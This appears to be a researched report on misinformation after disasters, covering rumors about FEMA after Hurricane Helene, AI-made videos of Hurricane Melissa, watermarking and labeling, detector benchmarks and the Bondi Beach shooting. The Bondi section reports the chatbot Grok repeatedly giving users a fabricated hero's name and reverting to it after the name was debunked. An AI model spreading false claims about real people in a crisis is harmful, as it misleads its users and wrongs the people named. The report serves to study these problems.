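One rumor can be traced to a public meeting that officials in Rutherford County, North Carolina, held on 2 October about the damage and the search for survivors. Within hours, according to The New York Times' *Another Hurdle in Recovery From Helene*, social media users were describing it as a secret discussion about seizing land or mining lithium. Others claimed that the government had created the hurricane to get at lithium in the village of Chimney Rock, which has no lithium mines.

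Trump said that the government was withholding help from Republican areas and that FEMA had no responders in North Carolina. FEMA's head, Deanne Criswell, replied that about 3,400 federal workers were helping there, as Scientific American's *Why Disasters Like Hurricanes Milton and Helene Unleash So Much Misinformation* reported.

The weather-control theory is hard to trace to anyone. Its most prominent supporter, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, posted "Yes they can control the weather," which drew 43 million views, according to The War Horse. But PolitiFact had rated the theory false the day after landfall, so Greene was repeating a story already in circulation. PolitiFact's post had 11,400 views after ten days, and Greene's had almost 3,800 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because officials and other news outlets also rebutted the theory,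 and some of Greene's viewers came to ridicule it.

Attribution would have added little here. Greene and Trump spoke under their own names, and finding the maker of the puppy picture would not have persuaded Kremer to delete it. Exposure also may not discourage someone who wants attention. Starbird recalls an X user who deliberately posted false reports during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 under the name Comfortably Smug. Others called him out, but he remained an influencer, and Starbird thinks the episode probably helped him.

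### What Chinese and Russian accounts added

Foreign accounts mostly joined in after Americans had started spreading false claims. *Are foreign adversaries China and Russia amplifying hurricane misinformation?* (Cercone, 2024) reports that, according to Graphika, Spamouflage, the Chinese network behind the Maui campaign, was among the state-linked actors amplifying false claims about Helene. A Chinese state-funded radio station repeated Trump's claim about migrants. Graphika's analysts said such Chinese activity usually attracted little engagement from real users.

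The best-documented Russian example concerns Hurricane Milton. An X account created in June published AI-generated pictures of a flooded Disney World as its only post. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti then shared one of the pictures on Telegram as if it were real, and other Russian sites did the same. NewsGuard traced the pictures but did not establish who owned the account, which could belong to a campaign or to someone who rarely uses X.

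RIA Novosti brought a fake to a new audience, but that audience was largely Russian. It may have posted the fake as much to make the United States look helpless to Russians as to mislead people in Florida. If platforms had removed every foreign account that Cercone describes, Greene's post and the $750 claim would have remained.

Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, said on 3 October that there was "some belief" that the misinformation came from abroad, but he did not provide evidence when PolitiFact asked. Five days later, Criswell said that foreign states had been involved in misinformation about Maui, but that she had no information that they were doing the same with Helene.

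### Effects on relief workers and survivors

The clearest disruption came on 12 October, when FEMA learned of a possible threat of violence against its staff in North Carolina and stopped sending teams from door to door. The teams worked from fixed locations instead, and on 14 October FEMA announced that home visits would soon resume. Early reports of an armed militia were also partly rumor, since the sheriff in Rutherford County arrested one man and said he had acted alone.

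False claims about FEMA could plausibly have contributed to the threat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found posts on X, each with more than a million views, that called for militias to resist FEMA or warned that someone would shoot its workers if they kept "blocking/seizing aid". But the timing alone doesn't establish which posts, if any, influenced the man in Rutherford County.

FEMA also worried about survivors who did not apply for help. Keith Turi, who was running its response and recovery work, said, without giving a number, that conspiracy theories were "stopping people from registering for assistance", as Barr (2024) reported in *As Trump pushes false FEMA claims, officials warn of 'extremely damaging' impacts*. Another senior official, Willie Nunn, said the next day that rumors were rampant but that he had not heard of any affecting the response in Florida. Samantha Montano,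 who researches emergency management, said that someone who thinks FEMA will seize an empty house may stay in it while it fills with mold.

Answering rumors also takes time from people who have little to spare. When the storm hit Rutherford County on 27 September, 911 operators there received more than 500 missing-person requests within hours. Kerry Giles, who normally ran the county's public transit, had to handle calls from the press and tell residents about rescues and supplies. Denying rumors of a land grab left less time for that work.

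All of these effects came from written or spoken claims. The documented harm from the AI images is that viewers felt misled. A forensics expert quoted in the AI Incident Database warned that fakes can complicate disaster response and damage trust, but did not describe any rescue delayed by the puppy picture. This is unsurprising, since the picture contained no address or request. A false call for help, like those after the Noto earthquake, is more dangerous to rescuers even without an image.

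The separation is imperfect because users attached claims about FEMA's money to the picture. The picture may have made those claims more persuasive or gotten the attention of people who would have ignored plain text. Researchers would have to compare the same claims with and without the picture to measure these effects.

### How FEMA's rumor page worked

FEMA has answered rumors for decades. In the 1990s, staff monitored television and radio all day and tried to correct what was wrong. FEMA put a rumor page online during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and made others for particular disasters. NPR counted only four disasters with their own page, including Helene, out of hundreds of major disasters since 2020. PolitiFact also lists a page for Hurricane Ida in 2021 and earlier ones for Sandy, Harvey and Irma.

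FEMA published its Helene rumor page on 4 October, eight days after landfall. The announcement listed five rumors, each with a verdict and an explanation (FEMA, 2024), and FEMA later added more entries and a keyword search. Staff followed what people were saying online and responded to specific claims. The page did not say who had started a rumor, and FEMA did not need to know, because an official rumor page works the same way whether the source is a foreign campaign, a paid poster or a worried neighbor.

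Many entries in the announcement and in FEMA's *Hurricane Rumor Response* concerned a real event or policy that people had misunderstood:

| Rumor | FEMA's answer | The real thing nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors get only $750 | This is a first payment for essentials, and more may follow | The payment exists |
| FEMA has run out of money | It has enough for immediate needs | FEMA said it had to watch its funds for the rest of the season |
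| Disaster money went to migrants | Congress funds that help separately | FEMA helped to administer the separate grants |
| FEMA is running detention camps | The sites house relief workers | The sites existed and had guards |
| FEMA stopped helping after the threat | Staff moved to fixed locations | Home visits did stop for a time |

The answer about camps is particularly good because it explains what people may have seen. More than 1,600 FEMA staff were in North Carolina by 23 October, and housing them in temporary camps left hotel rooms free for others. This comes close to Starbird's advice to offer a better frame as well as better facts. The answer about migrants is weaker. The money did not come from the Disaster Relief Fund, but the announcement did not mention FEMA's role in the migrant grants. A suspicious reader who learned of that role elsewhere could take the omission for a cover-up.

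A rumor page also needs people to share it. Rebecca Rouse, a former FEMA employee, sent the page to friends and family, who forwarded it to faith leaders, elected officials and charities. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, told Scientific American that such a page gives people something legitimate to share when they want to help, but that it cannot remove the fear or anger that made the rumor attractive.

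### Evidence on official corrections

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians* (Andrews, Fichet and colleagues, 2016), which studied two Twitter rumors. During a hostage siege in Sydney in December 2014, people claimed that police were raiding homes in the suburb of Lakemba. The following month, others claimed that hijackers had taken over a plane from the Canadian airline WestJet. In both cases, the police or the airline denied the story on Twitter, other users spread the denial, and tweets repeating the rumor dwindled.

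Conditions were favorable for these denials because the police knew whether they were raiding Lakemba, WestJet knew whether it had lost control of a plane, and each could answer in one sentence. The rumors might also have faded without a denial. We can't rule this out because there was no comparison case in which the police or the airline stayed silent.

A rumor from Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, that officials were checking immigration status at shelters, was harder to settle. Hunt, Wang and Zhuang (2020) examined it in *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing through Twitter during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma*. Houston's city government publicly denied the rumor during Harvey. But before Irma, the sheriff of Polk County, Florida, announced that officers would check identification at shelters and take people with outstanding warrants to jail. The sheriff was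 not talking about immigration status, but undocumented families still had reason to be nervous about officials' assurances, since an accurate correction about one shelter can be a poor guide to another.

Experiments allow a fairer test because researchers can randomly assign who sees a correction. Vraga and Bode (2017), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, compared corrections from an ordinary user and from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A single correction from the agency reduced false beliefs without harming its credibility, while a single correction from another user did not reduce them. In Brazil, however, Carey, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks*, found that corrections about the Zika virus failed to reduce the false beliefs they addressed and made people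 less accurate about other facts. Corrections about yellow fever, a more familiar disease, worked better but did not change how people planned to protect themselves.

That last finding should concern disaster agencies, which mainly want people to evacuate or apply for help. A survivor could accept that $750 is only a first payment and still not apply.

A newer approach replaces the fixed answer with a conversation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a chatbot that responded to people's particular reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. Rand suggested to Scientific American that FEMA could supply such a chatbot with the contents of its rumor page. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and people who think FEMA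 is stealing land are unlikely to open a chat window on its website. A chatbot that gave one wrong answer about an evacuation could also do serious harm.

Even a persuasive correction has no effect on people who never see it. A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, described in ASIS's *Popular, Profitable, and False*, found that posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones drew 408 million views on X during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, more than information from ten key emergency-response outlets.

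### Why distrust weakens a denial

The main limit of an official rumor page is that people who distrust the agency discount what it says about itself. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Stacey Puzio, who owned a bar in Jonesborough, Tennessee, said that many local conservatives were "not fond of the government". Discounting the agency's denials can be reasonable for someone who holds that view.

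Suppose a reader thinks FEMA would certainly deny a false accusation, and would deny a true one with probability d. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the accusation is true change as follows once FEMA denies it:

odds after the denial = odds before × d

Suppose two readers each start out 50 percent sure that the accusation is true. The first trusts FEMA and sets d at 0.1, so belief in the accusation falls to about 9 percent. The second thinks FEMA nearly always lies and sets d at 0.9, so belief falls only to about 47 percent. Both read the same page and reasoned correctly from their assumptions. Making the denial clearer or repeating it would not help the second reader much, because the problem is the high value of d.

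Under the same formula, a denial from a different messenger can lower belief further. Representative Chuck Edwards, a Republican from western North Carolina, wrote to constituents that nobody had engineered Helene to seize lithium. He also said on television that FEMA was not turning people away or confiscating equipment, but added that there was much he wanted it to do differently, according to Asheville Watchdog's *Chuck Edwards Condemns Hurricane Helene Response Myths Spread by GOP Colleagues*. Edwards had little reason to protect a Democratic administration. If the distrustful reader thinks he would deny a true accusation only one time in five, his denial lowers that reader's belief in the accusation from 50 to about 17 percent.

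Starbird would go further and welcome help from people who had spread conspiracy theories, since their followers may listen to them. Pointing out their hypocrisy could wait until after the emergency. Accepting their help is sensible during a storm, but public safety then depends partly on people who may promote the next rumor.

An agency can also lower d by admitting facts that make it look bad. In its entry about the October threat, FEMA admitted that its teams had stopped knocking on doors. If officials deny everything, readers can't tell an honest denial from a dishonest one. Government denials after the 2026 Venezuelan earthquakes raised the same problem.

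### FEMA after 2024

FEMA was still adding to its Helene rumor page after Congress approved another $29 billion for disaster relief in December 2024, and its *Common Disaster-Related Rumors* still directed readers there in November 2025. By then FEMA was in a much weaker position. David Richardson took over the agency in May 2025 with a plan to cut its headquarters from about 6,000 employees to no more than 2,000 by November, as he said in Michigan Public's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reports that in September 2025 FEMA closed the division that helped the public prepare for disasters. Its work was broader than answering rumors, but people who already know how disaster aid works are probably harder to mislead about it.

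The choice of leader may also affect trust in FEMA. Cameron Hamilton, a former acting head of the agency whom Trump had by May 2026 nominated to lead it, has admitted sharing misinformation about it on social media. In *Your Anti-Disinformation Safety Chain for Danger Season*, an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Cell (2026) cites this as a sign of FEMA's decline. It could also make Hamilton more credible to people who believed the same rumors, if Starbird is right about unlikely allies.

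Some of the work of answering rumors has moved to state and local officials. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety published its own answers in *Ground Truth*, where it denied that the state had evicted survivors from tiny houses built by Amish volunteers. Local officials told Long that they were better prepared for rumors two years after the storm. But Bittle (2026) reported in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that emergency managers elsewhere still could not keep up.

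FEMA was still answering rumors in November 2026. A Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights had come just before a test of the emergency alert system on 17 November, and social media users cited all three to predict a national catastrophe. Some told people to prepare for 90 days without power or supplies. FEMA replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here", according to Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026). People who distrusted FEMA had no reason to accept that reply, but anyone could check that FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission had announced the test in September, before the outages.

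## Hurricane Melissa in 2025: AI videos, watermarks and labels

The best-known fake from Hurricane Helene was a still picture. Thirteen months later, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, people were sharing AI-made videos with speech and sound effects. OpenAI had released a new video model, Sora 2, with its own app on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI, 2025). Melissa struck Jamaica four weeks later, on 28 October, with winds of about 185 mph. Experts called the hurricane the first big natural disaster since the release, according to *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025).

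The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the news agency AFP found dozens of fake videos before the storm arrived, most of them with Sora's watermark. Some showed dramatic newscasts, flooded streets, sharks and people crying for help. Others made light of the danger, showing characters with strong Jamaican accents partying, swimming or riding jet skis. Amy McGovern, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma, told AFP that such fakes undermine the government's message to prepare and would eventually cost lives. The worry is more concrete here than with the Helene image of a girl and a puppy, because a video of neighbors enjoying the storm implies that it is safe to stay. But none of the reports identified anyone who stayed because of a video, and some of the audience was nowhere near Jamaica. *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* (Elmas, 2025)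 found Sora clips on Facebook accounts in Australia and New Zealand.

TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen of the videos, and several accounts devoted to sharing them, after AFP pointed them out. It could do this without knowing who ran the accounts, but somebody had to find the videos first. TikTok's rules already required people to disclose realistic AI content, but only some of the videos had a label. Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said fakes were also reaching her through many WhatsApp groups, where outsiders can't count them.

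Most of the people involved probably had no political aim. Henry Ajder, who advises companies and governments on AI, told Chan and Sobhan that most of the fakes looked like attempts to get clicks, and that some creators simply wanted to make something interesting. One copy of a popular video of sharks in a hotel pool carried the name of a TikTok account whose profile advertised AI visual effects from the Dominican Republic. The video wasn't on that account's page, so it's unclear who made it.

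### One clip and two hurricanes

One fake video showed a huge, doughnut-shaped cloud through a plane window. It drew millions of views, and the US weather agency NOAA confirmed that it was fake, according to The Independent's *Watch out*. Hurricane clouds can reach 55,000 feet, and commercial jets can't fly above about 43,000, so no passenger could have filmed it.

Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced the video to a TikTok post from 26 October, two days before landfall, the earliest copy it found. The caption began, "This is not real, it is a simulation made with ai", and the account described itself as "AI disaster curiosity". Copies then spread on Facebook, X and Instagram as footage of Melissa. Fact Crescendo's *Real Storm, Fake Footage* traced the plane-window clip to the TikTok account earthimpacts, where it carried TikTok's AI label and the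 uploader had not said that it showed Melissa. Elmas traced a view of the storm from above to the same account.

The clip that someone relabeled as Hurricane Polo in September 2026 also shows a hurricane from a plane window. Lead Stories traced it to the Instagram account earthimpacts25, which had posted it on 26 October 2025. Given the matching date, subject and account name, the same creator almost certainly posted both, and they are probably the same clip. But none of the fact-checkers makes this connection, and Full Fact noticed that the TikTok account had posted many similar aerial views, so there could be two clips.

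Nobody in this sequence needed to plan a deception. The creator said in the caption that the video was a simulation, but when someone downloaded the video, the file didn't include the caption. A second person who saw a video of a hurricane from a plane, during a week of news about Melissa, could honestly have assumed it was Melissa. Others could then have shared it as a warning or with a prayer. The account bajasurmap, which linked the video to Polo, used hashtags for Baja California Sur, and its owner may have wanted to inform people there.

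Some of the people who spread the clip may have known it would mislead viewers. The creator posted it when Melissa was already in the news, and the Instagram caption included both #realstorm and #madewithai. Whoever first added Melissa's name could have seen the AI disclosure and ignored it. Fact-checkers identified only the probable creator, who had already done what TikTok's rules required.

### Three ways to mark a file

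The disclosure would have been more useful if it had stayed with the video, and several kinds of mark are meant to do this.

A visible watermark is a logo in the picture itself. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* explains that Sora's logo moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out. But Chan and Sobhan note that other software can remove such logos fairly easily, sometimes leaving a blurred patch. The Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage* describes Melissa videos with cropped or blurred watermarks.

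An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes too small to notice. In a simple textbook version, the software uses a secret key to choose a random pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel. It brightens the plus pixels slightly and darkens the minus ones by the same amount. A detector with the key then checks whether the plus pixels are brighter on average. The strength of the evidence, in standard deviations above chance, is about

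z = s√N / σ

where s is the size of the change, N is the number of pixels and σ is how much brightness normally varies. With a change of 0.5 on a 255-step scale, a million pixels and a σ of 50, z is 10, so chance is not a realistic explanation. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area halves z to 5. If compression also wipes out half of the change, z falls to 2.5, and about six in 1,000 unmarked pictures would score that high by accident. That is far too many for a platform that checks millions of files. Cropping and resizing also move the pattern, so the detector has to find it again.

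Watermarks from Google's SynthID and similar commercial systems can survive many ordinary edits. Eurovision News Spotlight used SynthID's detector, then available only to early testers, to identify a Google-made video that had almost half a million views and no AI label. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites research in which attacks such as adding noise or regenerating the content erased up to 99 percent of a watermark's signal. Other researchers forged watermarks on human work. Companies also use incompatible systems, and some models that people run on their own computers add no watermark.

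Signed provenance data is a record attached to the file, usually in a format called C2PA or Content Credentials. The AI tool calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. It combines the hash with a statement that AI made the file, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. The record is very hard to forge without the secret key, but someone can easily delete it, or film the screen to get a new file without one. Some tools instead add an unsigned field, which anyone can edit.

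Even an intact record helps only if the platform checks for it. Meta's image generator used a metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognized some of the resulting images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Some platforms also use classifiers, programs that analyze the picture itself to predict whether AI made it. Pinterest uses them to find AI-made images without obvious markers, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

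Reposting a video can remove the record of its origin even when nobody intends it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that platforms commonly strip provenance data from files after upload. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass on a file without that data, and the first platform's label isn't carried over either. The second platform could still detect an invisible watermark if the AI tool added one, the watermark survived and the platform has the right detector.

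All of these marks identify a tool, but usually not the person who used it. They therefore suit unorchestrated content, since a mark means the same thing whoever posts the file. It also means the defense changes whenever people switch tools. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled its service for software developers to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. One reason was Sora's heavy use of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI now has a plan to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

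The pattern continued after Sora closed. In October 2026, an X account posted a video of a giant wave engulfing a ship. Lead Stories found AI-labeled copies from as early as March but could not identify the creator. According to a detection tool, the video was probably made with Seedance 2, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance.

### How often platforms display labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms in October 2025, the month Melissa struck. It uploaded 516 posts of AI content it had made and checked whether labels appeared. The platforms correctly labeled only 169. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues then tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with files that came from ten AI tools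 and carried standard AI marks.

| Audit | Platforms | Share labeled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | All five together | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each |
| Indicator, March 2026 | YouTube | About 50% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | TikTok | About a third |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Four platforms, test uploads | 61% |
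| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Four platforms, existing deepfakes | 33% |

Labeling improved on every platform except Instagram between Indicator's first and second audits, and Google had begun to add provenance data more consistently. The 61 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, because Rijsbosch and colleagues used different platforms and more tools. It is still disappointing, given that the files were marked as AI-generated.

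The last row of the table is closer to what people see after a disaster. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts using terms related to AI and to risks such as threats to public security or health. Experts then checked 500 of them for deepfakes, defined as realistic artificial or altered content that could pass for genuine. Only a third of the deepfakes had a label from the platform, and their median view count was 160,000. Part of this gap may be unavoidable because the definition included fakes made with other techniques, such as game footage, which no AI tool would have marked.

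Earlier audits found that platforms relied heavily on posters to label their own content. In an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that specialized in AI content, summarized by Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators had labeled about 30 percent of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12 percent, while TikTok had labeled 1 percent. Relying on posters works for honest hobbyists like the maker of the hurricane clip, but much less well for people who copy the clip and may not know that they have anything to disclose. The September 2026 audit found that platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves, which is useful because labeling then depends less on what posters know.

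### How viewers respond to labels

Many viewers of the Melissa videos missed or ignored the AI marks on them. Under a video of an old man who refused to move "for a little breeze", one TikTok user wrote, "God please protect grandpa's home and mango tree." Another asked the man for updates on his property. Eurovision News Spotlight describes a clip of floodwater washing a man away. The clip had a Sora logo and an AI hashtag, but many commenters wondered whether anyone had helped him. Comments don't show what share of viewers believed a video, since people who recognized the fake may have scrolled on. But some commenters clearly didn't see the Sora logo or didn't know what it meant.

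Experiments on labels have had mixed results. Rijsbosch and colleagues review studies in which labels helped people recognize AI content and helped counter misinformation. Users also generally wanted platforms to label all AI content. Other studies found that labeled AI content can still affect people, and that a label can reduce belief in true claims. Labels can also reduce engagement, which might slow the spread of a fake but also gives creators a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

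Labeling some fakes can make the unlabeled ones more believable. Some of this extra trust is rational, and how much depends on the share of fakes that get a label. Suppose 30 of 100 dramatic storm videos are fake, and a platform labels a third of the fakes and no genuine videos. That leaves 20 fakes among 90 unlabeled videos, or 22 percent, so a missing label should make a viewer only a little less suspicious. If the platform labeled 90 percent of the fakes, just 3 of the 73 unlabeled videos would be fake, or about 4 percent. A viewer who took a missing label as proof of authenticity would then usually be right, but would be easily fooled by any of the remaining three.

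Platforms currently miss many fakes, and they could reduce this problem by telling users so. They could also label videos with intact camera records as genuine, but most witnesses in a disaster would have no such record, and viewers might unfairly doubt those witnesses.

### Detectors on crisis videos

When a file has no mark, a platform or fact-checker can only judge the video itself. The most relevant test is RA-Bench, introduced in August 2026 in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It is built from real footage of disasters, wars, accidents and other public events. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame and a written description of each of 1,830 real clips, and had them generate video from there. The resulting 16,056 fakes begin with an authentic image, much as they would if someone animated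 a news photograph.

The commercial generators did little to prevent this. Liang and colleagues sent the same 1,830 requests to five companies, whose safety filters rejected some of them. Judging by the totals, the companies returned 8,736 videos for 9,150 requests, or about 95 percent.

Liang and colleagues first tested seven specialized detectors. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real video, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. These detectors had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 percent on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench, their average ranged from 43.9 to 57.3 percent, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairs, the AUC was below 50 percent, which means the detector tended to give real videos higher "fake" scores than the fakes.

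A platform would also have to limit false alarms. When each of the seven detectors was set to flag 5 percent of real videos, they caught on average 6.7 percent of the fakes from freely available generators and 4.4 percent of those from commercial ones. Flagging 5 percent of all videos at random would do about as well. If 100 of every 1,000 storm videos were fake, a detector at this setting would catch roughly 4 to 7 of them and wrongly flag 45 real videos, some of which might show people who need help.

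General-purpose AI models did somewhat better. The best one in the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4 percent when asked only whether videos were real or fake. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on real videos and its accuracy on fake ones. Gemini's fell to 54.3 percent on videos from Seedance 2.0. Newer models may detect fakes better, but newer generators may also make fakes that are harder to detect.

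People had trouble with the same videos. Human reviewers recognized 68.6 percent of the fakes from freely available generators as artificial, 52.9 percent of those from commercial generators and 40.7 percent of those from Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers judged the same 633 fakes to be real, and Gemini's balanced accuracy on those videos was under 55 percent.

Sharing made detection even harder. Liang and colleagues simulated how videos change as they circulate on social media, and tested AI models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect fakes. These models caught 46.0 percent of the fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4 percent after it. This may be the study's most important result, because a fake made after a disaster has usually been copied repeatedly by the time it reaches a fact-checker.

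RA-Bench is a hard test in some ways. Its fakes start from a real image and have no sound, so detectors couldn't use an odd voice or an impossible scene such as a shark in a hotel pool. The seven specialized detectors didn't include Hive, the commercial tool that rated the Polo clip 99.9 percent likely to be AI-made. Lead Stories had also found the creator's original post of that clip. A search for earlier copies can work even after compression has ruined the technical traces, and it also catches old genuine footage.

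Tools that check for a company's own marks have problems too. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of the detectors it found.

### Labeling laws in the EU, China and India

Several governments now require labels. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and people or organizations that use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that they did. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a four-month grace period for systems already on the market ended in early December.

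The disclosure duty exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could cover much of social media. A hobbyist who posts a storm simulation or a relative who shares it might not have to disclose anything, although someone who makes videos for income has a weaker claim to the exemption. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels as one possible measure but doesn't strictly require them or specify what they should look like.

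China gives platforms a more definite role. Its labeling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden marks in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and tell users what they find. They can also label a post as suspected AI content if it has no mark but shows other signs of AI. Because detectors perform poorly, these graded labels reflect the uncertainty better than a simple yes or no.

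India amended its internet rules in February 2026. AI services must label realistic synthetic content, and large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answer. This would cover people whom the EU's personal exception leaves out. But someone who believes a copied clip is real will answer no, and the platform's check then depends on the same fragile marks and detectors.

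These duties are separate from laws that punish individual posters. They mostly work without attribution, because a company can mark every file without knowing who will misuse it. Their effect on misinformation after disasters is still unknown. The EU's rules are only a few months old, and a company outside these jurisdictions, or a person running a model at home, may ignore them. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI labeling law, told Indicator that the poor audit results show voluntary commitments can't be relied on. The companies will now have to do better in some markets, and repeating the audits there in 2027 would be useful.

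### Why "AI-made" does not mean "false"

Germani and Spitale object to treating an AI label as a warning about accuracy. A watermark records which model produced something, and people use models to write both true and false things. A relief agency could use AI to translate a flood warning or draw a map of shelters. Viewers who have learned that "AI-generated" means "fake" could then ignore correct advice. Someone could also forge a watermark on a real photograph to discredit it.

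The objection is strongest for text and illustrations. A video that looks like eyewitness footage also implies that a camera recorded the event. If AI generated the whole scene, that is false even when a similar flood really happened. A label is then relevant, although, as with the girl and the puppy, it doesn't settle the point people are using the image to argue. Photographs sharpened or partly edited with AI are harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 exclude standard edits such as cropping and color correction, and include changes that alter the meaning, such as inserting an object.

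Germani and Spitale would rather that people explain how they made something and that audiences be taught to judge information, though they accept watermarks as a way to find automated mass production. Explaining the process suits an author or newsroom that stands behind its work, but it offers less protection against anonymous copies. The creator of the hurricane clip explained the process in plain English in a "what if" caption, which was missing from the first repost.

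Perfect AI labels would also have missed much of the false material about Melissa, because it was real footage of other storms. For a time on the day of landfall, TikTok's top result for the hurricane was a compilation with more than 1.3 million views. Eurovision News Spotlight found that most of its clips had already appeared as footage of earlier storms, and a US flag was visible in one of them. Full Fact examined another compilation and found that 15 of its 16 clips had been online before the hurricane reached Jamaica. Elmas traced clips in a similar video to Mexico, Vietnam, Myanmar and the Spanish island of Majorca. Fact-checkers investigated such clips by searching for older copies. A signed camera record with a date and place could also have exposed them, but only if the original cameras had made one and every later upload had preserved it.

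## The Bondi Beach shooting of 2025: false claims produced by chatbots and image tools

On 14 December 2025 a father and son opened fire at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and wounding dozens. Minutes after the attack began at 6:40 p.m., Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner who had moved from Syria, tackled one of the gunmen and took his weapon. Video of this was on X about an hour later. Users asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, who the man was and whether the footage was real, and Grok repeatedly gave false answers. Grok could produce a new falsehood in reply to an honest question, whereas after earlier disasters somebody had to make, copy or relabel one before it could spread.

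### An invented hero

At 9:46 p.m. an X post shared an article from a site called The Daily that identified the man in the video as Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, found that the site's domain had been registered that day, with an address in Iceland. The article put the attack on Saturday afternoon instead of Sunday evening, and its hospital interview and praise from the prime minister were fabricated. Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, noted that the site's sidebar showed different random pictures each time the page reloaded.

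The article was a deliberate fabrication, probably made with AI's help. Crikey's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) reports that two detectors rated the text as likely AI-written, but that is weak evidence because such detectors are unreliable. Nobody seems to have identified the author, and doing so would have achieved little by the next morning because Facebook users were already sharing screenshots of the article. Indicator reports that Laura Loomer, who had also shared the Helene puppy picture, was among many people who falsely claimed that al Ahmed was Christian, native to Australia or both.

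By about 11 p.m., the television network 7News had named al Ahmed, and experts had called the site a fake. Grok first repeated the Crabtree story at 12:25 a.m. According to Crikey's timeline, it gave the false name to several users over the next hour or so, then started giving both names, and then called the story AI-generated fake news. At 4 a.m. it was again presenting Crabtree as the hero.

Some users apparently wanted Grok to support a claim rather than inform them. One told another user that the hero was Crabtree, then asked Grok who Crabtree was. Crikey's reporter didn't think Grok's answers had spread widely, and considered Grok far from the biggest source of misinformation about the attack.

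### A survivor accused of acting

Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had just moved to Australia, survived a bullet that grazed his head. A photograph of his injuries appeared on X about two hours after the shooting. An AI-made image then showed a woman painting blood on the face of a smiling man who looked like Ostrovsky. The fake image had more than 41,000 likes on X by 17 December, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025). Captions called the attack a false flag and Ostrovsky a crisis actor, the same accusations that Starbird had collected after shootings in 2016.

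Somebody almost certainly made this image to deceive. The man's clothes resembled Ostrovsky's, which suggests that the maker gave an AI tool genuine pictures. Many posts cropped out the background, which in an uncropped version showed bystanders with mangled hands and a car that split in two. The people who shared those posts may have believed them.

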